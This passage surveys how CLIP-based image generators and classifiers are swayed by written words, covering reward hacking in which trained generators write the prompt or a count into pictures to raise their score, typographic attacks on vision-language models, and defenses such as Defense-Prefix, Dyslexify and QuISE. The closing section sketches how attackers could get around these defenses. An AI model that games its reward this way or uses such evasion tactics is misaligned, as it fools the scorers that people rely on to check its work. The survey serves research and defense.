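In the dog example, the program could raise the image's score for "pizza" by drawing food or letters. Letters are easier because a word needs only some contrasting strokes. They don't have to be neat, since CLIP matched even "Gat" with "cat".

Materzyńska and colleagues used VQGAN and CLIP to generate pictures for ordinary words and for random strings such as "vfnpcd". The random strings were more likely to produce lettering, probably because they have no obvious appearance, which leaves only their letters to draw.

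The program can also raise the score without adding anything recognizable to the picture. *FuseDream* (2021) altered photographs slightly in the direction of CLIP's gradient and reports that they looked almost identical to the originals but scored much higher. In another test, the program started from a generated image of a dog and optimized for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture still showed a dog.

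A strong image prior limits the program to plausible pictures. A generator that has learned from photographs, for example, can't easily produce the fine noise that fools CLIP, but it can produce letters if its training photographs contained them. BigGAN should therefore be less able to spell out a prompt than VQGAN, which is more flexible, though none of these studies compared the two.

Random crops also help against noise, because a pattern that fools CLIP in one crop often fails in another. They can also reduce the gain from lettering. Suppose a word adds 0.12 to the score of any crop in which CLIP can read it, and a quarter of the crops contain the whole word. The average gain is then 0.03. If the program also mirrors half the crops, and CLIP can't read mirrored text, the gain drops to 0.015. But the program can recover most of the gain lost to cropping by writing the word many times,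 so that nearly every crop contains it.

*CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) changed CLIP instead, by fine-tuning its image encoder on pictures with tiny alterations chosen to lower the match with their captions. The new model's gradients looked more like the objects in the text. It could guide a drawing program without crops or other altered copies, while ordinary CLIP failed completely without them. This training works well against noise, but it is unlikely to make the model ignore words, because legible letters are a much larger change than the ones it was trained to resist.

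### Removing the spelling directions

Materzyńska and colleagues looked for the part of CLIP's embedding that carries spelling, so that the guidance loop could ignore it. They learned a matrix $W$ that reduces each 512-number embedding to a shorter one, and computed the score from the shortened versions:

$$s_W(x,y)=\cos\big(W^{\top}x,\;W^{\top}y\big)$$

Each training example contained an ImageNet photograph, its label, a picture of a random word, the same word as text, and the photograph with that word written on it. For the "forget to spell" matrix, training pulled the photograph with the word toward the plain photograph and its label, and pushed the picture of the word away from the word as text. Training for the "learn to spell" matrix reversed these objectives. In both cases, a penalty, $\lVert I-WW^{\top}\rVert$, kept the matrix close to orthogonal, so that it selected directions from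 CLIP's embedding without distorting them much.

The researchers then generated 1,000 pictures from real words and 1,000 from random strings with each version of the score. They counted a picture as containing text if text-recognition software found a word that covered more than 10% of it and shared at least two letters with the prompt. The detection rate with the learn-to-spell version was 25 percentage points higher than with ordinary CLIP and 55 points higher than with the forget-to-spell version. Forget-to-spell therefore lowered the rate by about 29 points compared with ordinary CLIP.

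The count is rough because two shared letters is a lenient test and the 10% rule misses small words scattered across a picture. The reduction was larger for real words than for random strings. Forget-to-spell pictures still had text-like textures, but these looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. The matrix was trained on words in Latin letters, so it may have been worse at suppressing other shapes.

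The orthogonality penalty turned out to be essential. Without it, the forget-to-spell pictures collapsed into a single red pattern.

The same matrix raised labeling accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. It lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs from 56.7% to about 50%, so the discarded directions also held some information about objects.

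### Filtering the patches in SpectralCLIP

CLIPstyler is a style transfer program that repaints a photograph in a style the user names, such as "pop art". It changes the photograph so that its embedding moves in the direction from the text "Photo" to the name of the style. It applies the same goal to many small patches of the photograph. Each patch therefore has to match the style's name on its own, and a readable word is an easy way to do that.

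Xu, Xing and colleagues (2023) found in *SpectralCLIP* that CLIPstyler often spread the word "pop" across pictures in the pop art style, along with stray lips and faces. The paper names written words and unrelated objects as the main unwanted results of using CLIP to guide style transfer. CLIPstyler rejects some patches to limit these artifacts, and it produced many more of them when the researchers turned this off.

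Their remedy treats the image encoder's output as a signal with slow and fast variations. The encoder, ViT-B/32, cuts a picture into 49 patches and produces one vector for each, plus one for the whole picture. For each position in these vectors, the 50 values $x_0,\dots,x_{49}$ form a sequence. A cosine transform measures how strongly the sequence varies at each frequency $m$:

$$f_m=\sum_{i=0}^{49}x_i\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi m}{50}\left(i+\tfrac12\right)\right]$$

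SpectralCLIP sets $f_m$ to zero for some frequencies, reverses the transform, and replaces the original embedding with the filtered vector that represents the whole picture. Low frequencies correspond to large structures, including words and faces, while brush strokes and textures depend more on the other frequencies. Xu and colleagues settled on three filters and chose one for each style by looking at results for a single photograph.

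They tested the method on 100 photographs. The spelling score below measures how similar the picture is to the style's name under Materzyńska and colleagues' learn-to-spell matrix, so it should be higher when the name is written in the picture.

| Style | Spelling score, CLIP | Spelling score, SpectralCLIP | Ordinary score, CLIP | Ordinary score, SpectralCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon | 0.482 | 0.441 | 0.269 | 0.256 |
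| Pop art | 0.419 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.287 |
| Visionary art | 0.527 | 0.397 | 0.322 | 0.278 |
| Outsider art | 0.571 | 0.360 | 0.314 | 0.255 |

The spelling score fell by 9% to 37%, roughly twice the relative fall in the ordinary score. Some loss in the ordinary score is expected, because CLIPstyler normally maximizes it and lettering contributes to it. The numbers therefore don't show how much of that loss came from lettering and how much from style. The spelling score is also only a proxy for the number of words in the pictures.

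People's judgments are better evidence that the pictures improved. Thirty participants compared versions made with ordinary CLIP, the forget-to-spell matrix and SpectralCLIP. When asked about artifacts, they chose SpectralCLIP 74% of the time, ordinary CLIP 19% and forget-to-spell 6%. For overall quality, the shares were 55%, 34% and 10%. Forget-to-spell probably did so badly on artifacts because the question covered stray faces as well as words, and its pictures had less lettering but still contained the faces.

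SpectralCLIP also reduced lettering in text-to-image generation with VQGAN, using a different filter. With the nonsense prompt "irmin", the filtered image no longer matched the prompt, as expected when an image can match a word only by spelling it. Xu and colleagues can't explain why artifact size varies between styles, so someone still has to choose the filter for each new style by eye.

### Words in a picture used as a prompt

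Some generators take a CLIP image embedding as input. In OpenAI's unCLIP design, one model turns the prompt into a CLIP image embedding and a second model generates a picture from it. A user can also skip the first model and get variations of an existing picture by supplying its embedding. Image-prompt adapters add a similar input to other diffusion models, so a user can supply a picture along with a text prompt.

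These generators don't search for a high CLIP score, so adding letters has no advantage. Any misleading words come from the input picture. If the input is the dog photo with "pizza" written on it, the embedding contains information about both the dog and the word, and the output could show a dog, a pizza, some lettering or a mixture.

A wrong zero-shot label isn't enough to predict which of these will appear. Materzyńska and colleagues found in search experiments that the embedding of a photograph with a word on it usually still identifies the original photograph, so the generator may draw a dog even when CLIP labels the input "pizza". A user who wants only the subject or style of a picture can lower the risk by first cropping or painting out any words they don't want to keep.

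### Why most generators no longer use CLIP guidance

CLIP guidance was popular because it needed no training beyond the existing models. Commercial websites had used VQGAN-CLIP more than 10 million times by 2022. But it was slow because every picture required its own search. Crowson and colleagues measured 188 seconds per picture on a V100 graphics processor, compared with about 10 seconds for a public version of GLIDE, an OpenAI diffusion model.

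They estimated that training that GLIDE model took 19,200 hours of V100 time. The model saved roughly 178 seconds per picture, which would offset the training time after about 384,000 pictures. The commercial sites had already made far more than that, so a trained generator would clearly use less computing time overall for a popular service.

Prompt matching was not an obvious reason to switch at the time. Crowson and colleagues, who built VQGAN-CLIP, asked people to rate how well pictures matched their prompts. VQGAN-CLIP scored 4.6 out of 5, while GLIDE scored 3.3 with CLIP guidance and 2.3 without it. The test had only 12 prompts, which the team chose, and the public GLIDE models were much smaller than OpenAI's full version.

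Diffusion models can follow a prompt without CLIP's image encoder by using classifier-free guidance. At each step, the model makes one prediction with the prompt $c$ and one without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde v = v(\varnothing)+w\,\big[v(c)-v(\varnothing)\big]$$

A larger $w$ makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The training images determine what "following the prompt" looks like, so writing the prompt into the picture helps only if the training images often contained their own captions as text. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium uses this method, and FLUX.1-dev was trained to reproduce its effect in a single prediction. Neither model needs a CLIP score to make a picture.

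Some specialized tools still use CLIP guidance. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (Barber, Henry and Haile, 2026) uses it to design load-bearing structures from prompts such as "Water tower, dark black outline". CLIP scores the appearance while a physics simulator measures how far the structure bends. The program hides any material that carries no load before CLIP scores the design. This should also remove floating words, although letters could remain as part of the structure. For the prompt "a stack of letters", the program produced a tower with letter-shaped supports.

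### Text written to satisfy a reward

Developers now often improve a finished generator with reinforcement learning. The generator makes several pictures for a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds more likely. In a common method, the advantage of picture $i$ out of $G$ is

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

Suppose four pictures have CLIP scores of 0.24, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and only the last has the prompt written on it. Their average is 0.26, so the last picture has an advantage of +0.04 and the other three have slightly negative advantages. Training then makes the generator more likely to write the prompt into its pictures. Because reinforcement learning changes the generator itself, it can affect every later user, whereas CLIP guidance would spoil only one picture.

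In an early case, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the chatbot LLaVA instead of a CLIP score. LLaVA described each picture, and the generator was rewarded when the description resembled the prompt. When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number instead of drawing that many animals. One picture has eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA processes pictures with a CLIP encoder, so CLIP's sensitivity to words may have contributed, but any scoring model that reads text in images could make this mistake.

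In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write SVG, a code format for drawings. One reward was the CLIP score between the prompt and the finished drawing. The model learned to print the exact prompt in the drawing. SVG has a command for displaying text, so this took one short line of code, while drawing the object could take hundreds of numbers.

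The researchers deleted text commands before rendering the drawing to compute the reward, so writing out the prompt no longer increased it. A model could in principle still draw letters from lines and curves, but that would take much more code. Generators that produce pixels have no text command to delete, so a similar fix would need a text detector.

CLIP-based rewards remain common. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the plain CLIP score as one of its rewards. PickScore and HPSv2, two other popular rewards, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between generated pictures. That fine-tuning may lower the scores of pictures with stray words, since people would often prefer the picture without them.

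Generators trained on such rewards don't usually write the prompt into the picture. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with HPSv2 and with rewards that don't use CLIP. The common failure was distorted objects, such as extra limbs and bent tennis rackets, and HPSv2 also led to garish colors. HPSv2 scored the undistorted picture higher in only 108 of 202 pairs, barely better than chance.

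A generator's spelling ability may explain some of the difference. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something the generator already does occasionally, so a model that rarely produces legible words is unlikely to learn to write the prompt into the picture for a higher reward. Newer models spell much better, so they can learn this shortcut more easily.

In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium prompts that neither asked for text nor ruled it out, and counted the pictures in which a word from the prompt appeared. The original model produced 21 such pictures. It produced 218 after training with DiffusionOPD, a method that combined the skills of three specialist models.

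One specialist had trained on PickScore, another on rendering requested text accurately, and the third on drawing the right objects in the right arrangement. The text specialist is an obvious possible source of the unrequested text, because a model trained to write words from prompts may start doing it when the prompt doesn't ask for any. Training on PickScore could also have contributed, and the totals for the combined model don't show how much each contributed.

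Wang and colleagues' own method trains with the same specialists while teaching the model to finish a picture in four steps instead of forty. It reduced the count to 94, and a variant reduced it to 84, still four times the original. The method's average score on the standard tests was 0.890, slightly below DiffusionOPD's 0.902. Those tests reward correct spelling when a prompt asks for text, but the average doesn't include the count of unrequested words, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose DiffusionOPD, which writes them more often.

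## Making CLIP pipelines less sensitive to written words

An operator who wants written words to count for less in a CLIP score can change the texts, the image encoder or the images. In labeling tests, several of these changes recover much of the accuracy lost to misleading words. They differ widely in how much stored data they make unusable.

### What a running system has to recompute

A remedy that changes only the text leaves a system's stored image embeddings valid. Changing the image encoder means the operator has to embed the whole collection again, because old and new embeddings are not comparable.

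Embedding 10 million photos takes about 9 hours at the speed LAION's builders reached on one graphics processor, and embedding LAION-2B takes about 86 days. Re-embedding also requires the original images, and some links will no longer work for a group that kept only links. Classifiers trained on the old embeddings need retraining, and any thresholds need resetting.

Changing the text takes little compute only if there are few texts. A search has one query and a labeling system has a fixed list of labels, but a training-data filter would have to embed a changed caption for every image.

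### A learned word in front of the label

*Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) puts an invented word before each label, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The word is a single vector that the text encoder processes like the vector of any real word. Training adjusts only this vector and leaves both encoders unchanged.

The training images were photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, each paired with a copy that had a wrong class name written on it. The loss has two parts:

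$$L=L_{\text{defense}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The defense loss falls when CLIP classifies the altered copy correctly using the prefixed labels. The identity loss measures how much the prefix changes the label probabilities for the clean photograph. Without the identity loss, average accuracy on clean images dropped from 61.6% to 55.4%.

The table gives results for OpenAI's ViT-B/32. It includes two remedies that change the image embeddings: Materzyńska and colleagues' projection, which discards spelling directions, and PAINT, which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues introduced in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022).

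| Method | Clean images | Words added by computer | Photographed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Materzyńska projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

Defense-Prefix lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points and recovered 9.6 of the 27 points lost to words added by computer. On photographs where the words were part of the scene, it raised accuracy by an average of 17.7 points, but that average gives a set of 110 photographs the same weight as a set of 1,000. Weighting each photograph equally reduces the gain to about 13 points.

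The same prefix can protect other systems that use CLIP's text encoder. Azuma and Matsui tried it on RegionCLIP, which finds objects by comparing parts of an image with category names. When RegionCLIP was given the correct object outlines, written words lowered its score on COCO photographs from 65.5 to 25.0, and the prefix raised it to 41.0. When RegionCLIP had to find the regions itself, the prefix helped much less, raising the score from 11.0 to 14.4.

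A little algebra shows what the prefix has to do. Suppose it simply added the same vector $p$ to every label embedding. The gap between a wrong label $c$ and the correct label $o$ would then stay the same:

$$x'\cdot(y_c+p)-x'\cdot(y_o+p)=x'\cdot(y_c-y_o)$$

The prefix must therefore change different labels in different ways, and it can, because the text encoder processes it together with the label. In a search, even a fixed vector $p$ could help, because the engine compares many images with one query and $x_i\cdot p$ differs from image to image. A query such as "a photo of a [DP] cat" might move posters of the word "cat" down the list without re-embedding the images, but Azuma and Matsui did not test search.

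A simpler change to the text prompts is to use longer label descriptions. *From What to How* (2025) reports that templates and detailed descriptions made CLIP more robust, particularly to text in images, although the gains varied by type of failure.

### Adjusting stored embeddings with a matrix

Some remedies multiply the finished embeddings by a matrix. Azuma and Matsui point out that the Materzyńska projection requires updating the image features, but this can be done from the stored vectors without re-encoding the images. Multiplying a 512-number embedding by a square matrix takes about 260,000 multiplications, while running even a small CLIP image encoder takes billions.

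Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*, trained such a matrix and made its strength adjustable. They showed CLIP images with a wrong word on them and trained it to prefer the object's label to the written one. They then split the learned matrix into directions $v_i$, each with a strength $\sigma_i$, and raised the strengths to a power $t$. The score becomes

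$$\sum_i \sigma_i^{2t}\,(x\cdot v_i)(y\cdot v_i)$$

At $t=0$ this is the ordinary score. Positive values of $t$ favor the object and negative values favor the written word. Improving results for one worsened results for the other.

The adjustment can be applied entirely to the query by multiplying its components by the factors $\sigma_i^{2t}$, which leaves the stored image embeddings unchanged. A search engine could then use the same stored embeddings with a positive $t$ for "cat" and a negative $t$ for a brand name. For large adjustments, Afzali and colleagues recommend rescaling the embeddings, which also requires each image's new length. They tested image search with a matrix trained on gender. At the neutral setting, the top ten results for "an image of a police" changed from two women and eight men to five of each. They did not report whether the spelling matrix improves search.

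### Blending old and new weights

PAINT retrains the image encoder on images with wrong class names written on them, then mixes the old weights $\theta_0$ with the retrained weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more protection but can lower accuracy on other tasks, so Ilharco and colleagues chose it using separate validation images. On 110 photographs of objects with notes on them, accuracy for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rose by 41 points, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point. Azuma and Matsui measured a gain of only about 8 points on photographed words, but they used the smaller ViT-B/32 and different training images. Ilharco and colleagues found that larger models were easier both to mislead and to repair. The text encoder stays the same, so stored label embeddings remain valid, but every image embedding has to be recomputed.

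### Switching off the heads that pass on words

Dyslexify, released in 2025 and published in 2026, changes the image encoder without training it. The encoder is a vision transformer, which processes an image's patches in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads copy information from the patches into a separate vector called the class token, and each head weights the patches differently. After the last layer, the class token becomes the image embedding.

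Hufe and colleagues first trained simple classifiers on the class token after every layer to find where it begins to carry information about written words. The classifiers' accuracy at naming the object rose gradually through the network, but their accuracy at naming the written word stayed low in the early layers and rose sharply in the second half.

They then added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went to it. If $a_{h,t}(x)$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to patch $t$ of image $x$, and $M$ is the set of patches with text, the score is

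$$T_h=\sum_x\frac{\sum_{t\in M}a_{h,t}(x)}{\sum_t a_{h,t}(x)}$$

The program goes through the heads from the highest score down. If accuracy on images with wrong words improves when a head no longer adds anything to the class token, the program switches that head off. Otherwise, it skips the head. It stops after ten skips in a row, or when switching off the next head would bring the total drop in accuracy on clean images to one percentage point or more.

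Dyslexify needed to alter only 8 of 144 attention heads in ViT-B and at most 10% in any model. Accuracy on images with wrong class names written on them rose by 17 to 22 points across five models. On clean images from the same 100 classes, it changed by less than one point. The largest loss on any clean data set was 1.7 points, on images of aircraft types. In a CLIP-based model for skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy on one data set from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4%.

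Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix each did better on some tests. On ViT-L, Dyslexify scored 71.0% to Defense-Prefix's 62.2% on the set of 1,000 attack images, but Defense-Prefix scored 82.8% to Dyslexify's 60.6% on a set of 180. Finding the heads for Dyslexify on ViT-B took about an hour on one H200 graphics processor, compared with four hours to train a prefix. For a large collection, re-embedding the images would take far longer than either.

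Earlier layers may also play a part in reading. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) traced and adjusted the paths that carry written words, which cut the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%. Adjusting only the early layers also worked. This is compatible with Hufe and colleagues' finding if early layers process the shapes of letters in the patches and later heads copy the result into the class token, where their classifiers could detect it.

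Dyslexify protects the class token but leaves the patch vectors unchanged. LLaVA and some image-prompt adapters use the patch vectors, so written words can still affect these systems, as Hufe and colleagues acknowledge.

### Finding those heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labeled images to decide which heads to switch off. In *Label-Free Localization*, Liu and colleagues describe a method that can do without them. They break the output of each head in the last fifth of the layers into many features, only a few of which are active for any image. For each feature $c$, they collect the $N$ images that activate it most and compute their average similarity, the clarity score:

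$$\mathrm{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}x_i\cdot x_j$$

The method scores each feature by how alike its pictures look. A feature for lettering scores low, unlike one for Siamese cats, because its pictures of bottles, posters and watermarked landscapes have little in common except text. The method switches off heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. A second version adds text to unlabeled images and measures how strongly each feature depends on it, but needs a small set of test images to choose the cutoff.

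Liu and colleagues compared the methods on five models trained on LAION-2B. The table shows average accuracy. The last column gives accuracy on images to which an editing model added words in styles such as neon signs and billboards.

| Method | Clean images | 1,000 attack images | 110 photographs | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 81.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
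| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Clarity score with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The abstract reports a loss of up to 1% on clean images. That matches the average for the clarity score, but the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points. The gate in the last row switches off a selected head only when its output is unusually strong for the image, which reduced that model's loss to 0.4 points. However, Liu and colleagues tuned the gate on labeled images with misleading words, so the gated version is no longer label-free.

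On every model, switching off the selected heads recovered more accuracy on the edited images than switching off any of 20 random sets of the same size, though on the largest model the margin over the best random set was only 0.2 points. The clarity score used to select heads also depends on the images it is computed from. When the same five words appeared across the collection, the score became a poor guide to which heads to switch off in ViT-B/16. CLIP gives images with the same word similar embeddings, so a lettering feature can look as coherent as a feature for cats.

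*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) also adjusts learned features to resist misleading words, and Liu and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to Defense-Prefix. Liu and colleagues also adapted their own method to the image encoders of three chatbots, and it helped two of them modestly. With Gemma 3, switching off random heads did about as well as their method on two of three sets of misleading images.

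### Blurring text and storing it separately

The strongest simple defense in Hufe and colleagues' paper runs a text detector, blurs each piece of text it finds and gives the result to ordinary CLIP. On the paper's images with wrong class names added, this was more accurate than Dyslexify for all five models, with the largest gap being 79.6% to 68.8%. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.3 points. The added words were in standard fonts, which are easier to detect than graffiti or small handwriting.

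Blurring text requires running a text detector on every image, whereas Dyslexify adds no work once the attention heads are disabled. But blurring doesn't change images without detected text, so their stored embeddings remain valid. In a collection like LAION-2B, an operator could keep nearly half of the embeddings.

A system can also save the words before blurring them. Text recognition puts them in an ordinary text index, and the search engine combines the two:

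$$s_i=x_i^{\text{blurred}}\cdot y+\lambda\,m(T_i,q)$$

where $T_i$ is the text recognized in image $i$ and $m$ measures how well it matches the typed query $q$. With $\lambda=0$, a search for "cat" looks only for cats. A larger $\lambda$ suits a search for a receipt or a brand name. Immich's text search is a version of the second part, but its CLIP embeddings still come from unblurred images. The arrangement costs more than detection alone because the system has to recognize the words as well as find them, and it loses any lettering that the software detects but can't read.

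### Replacing words with irrelevant ones

Vision-language models that answer questions need a different approach, because whether a word is misleading depends on the question. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, replace suspect words with words that have nothing to do with the question or the picture. The method works from outside the model, so it can also protect closed models:

1. The model lists the text in the image and selects the pieces that could affect its answer. A text detector supplies their positions.
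2. The program makes two copies of the image, replacing each selected piece with a different irrelevant word in each copy.
3. The model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, the program uses that answer. Otherwise it keeps the answer for the original image.

The choice to change the text's meaning came from a preliminary test on 600 images with misleading text. Two models averaged 57.1% accuracy before any changes. Changing the text's appearance, such as with a different font or a light blur, raised this to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%.

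QuISE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy across all the attacks from 46.8% to 78.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 72.7% to 85.8%. Most of the gain came on attacks that used misleading text written by another vision-language model. On SCAM's photographs, QuISE raised Qwen's accuracy from 89.7% to 98.6%. Across four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and changed about 1% or fewer of the correct answers to wrong ones.

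Qwen kept about 80% of its performance on ordinary questions that require reading, but 40% with only one edited copy and no agreement check. Deleting the selected text instead of replacing it gave slightly higher accuracy under attack but kept far less reading ability.

Agreement between the copies does not prove that the text was irrelevant. If someone asks whether drivers may turn left and the program replaces the words on a "No left turn" sign, both copies could lead to the same wrong "yes". Sending the recognized text to a separate channel avoids this error because the words remain available, but the system then needs a way to determine whether they are reliable. QuISE also needs a question before it can edit anything, so it can't prepare images for a search index in advance. It doesn't change stored embeddings, but it requires at least two extra answers per question, plus finding and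 replacing the text.

### Effects on search, filtering and moderation

Most of these results come from labeling or question answering. The studies of Defense-Prefix, PAINT, Dyslexify, the label-free method and QuISE do not report how misleading words affect a search ranking, a training-data filter or a moderation classifier after the repair. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) used image search as a stand-in for CLIP-based filters, but it tested misspelled queries rather than words in images.

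Making an encoder less sensitive to written words should improve searches for objects such as cats but worsen searches for a logo with a name in it. Dyslexify lowered ViT-B's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% when the model had to pick the word in an image from a short list. Liu and colleagues did not measure this loss for their method. A shop that writes titles on its product photos before embedding them would probably lose part of the benefit of adding those titles. Document search would suffer most, since users are usually looking for the words.

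Turning off CLIP's reading heads is more promising for filtering training data. The modified model could score every image-caption pair in one pass and give low scores to captions that match only the lettering, as T-MARS does by masking the text. The two filters would be easy to compare on DataComp, but the new one might also reject good pictures whose captions also repeat their text, as T-MARS does.

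For moderation, the remedy depends on how the classifier works. Defense-Prefix can't help LAION's unsafe-content detector, which doesn't use the text encoder. It could change the stored concepts in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, but the checker's existing thresholds would no longer fit. A less text-sensitive image encoder might stop a harmless word from hiding an explicit photo. But it might also miss a slur written in an image, so the platform would need to extract any text from images and send it to a separate classifier.

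Meme classifiers such as Hate-CLIPper already receive the caption separately, so they would still have it if reading were switched off in the image encoder. They would, however, lose a backup for captions that the text-recognition software misreads, and they would need retraining on the new embeddings. Masking logos, as in *SLANT*, is a separate defense, because a logo without letters may not activate the reading heads.

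QuISE would probably not stop a planted document page from misleading a chatbot. If the page gives a false warranty period and the program replaces the number, the two copies contain no usable answer. The model may then refuse or give two different answers, and QuISE goes back to the original answer, which contains the false number.

### Attackers who know the defense

Hufe and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around Dyslexify. They argue that such a test is not feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to improve written text. But Qraitem and colleagues found effective words and logos by trial and error, without gradients, and an attacker could run the same search against a model with Dyslexify. An attacker could also use gradients, since CLIP guidance uses them to draw letters.

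Liu and colleagues state that they tested a fixed defense against fixed attacks. The heads they select respond more to how writing looks than to what it means. On ViT-B/16, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so a new wording or a common font should not evade the defense, but heavily distorted or very faint text might. When the gate is used, an attacker could also look for lettering that shifts the embedding while keeping each head's output just below its threshold.

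Azuma and Matsui tested their method on existing kinds of attack, not on attacks tailored to the defense, and so did Lu and colleagues. Someone who can query a system that uses Defense-Prefix could search for words that still change its labels. Blurring and QuISE both depend on finding the text first, so an attacker would look for lettering that the detector misses but the model can still read. An attacker may also be able to defeat QuISE just by making the answers for the two edited copies differ, because the program then returns the answer the attacker wanted.
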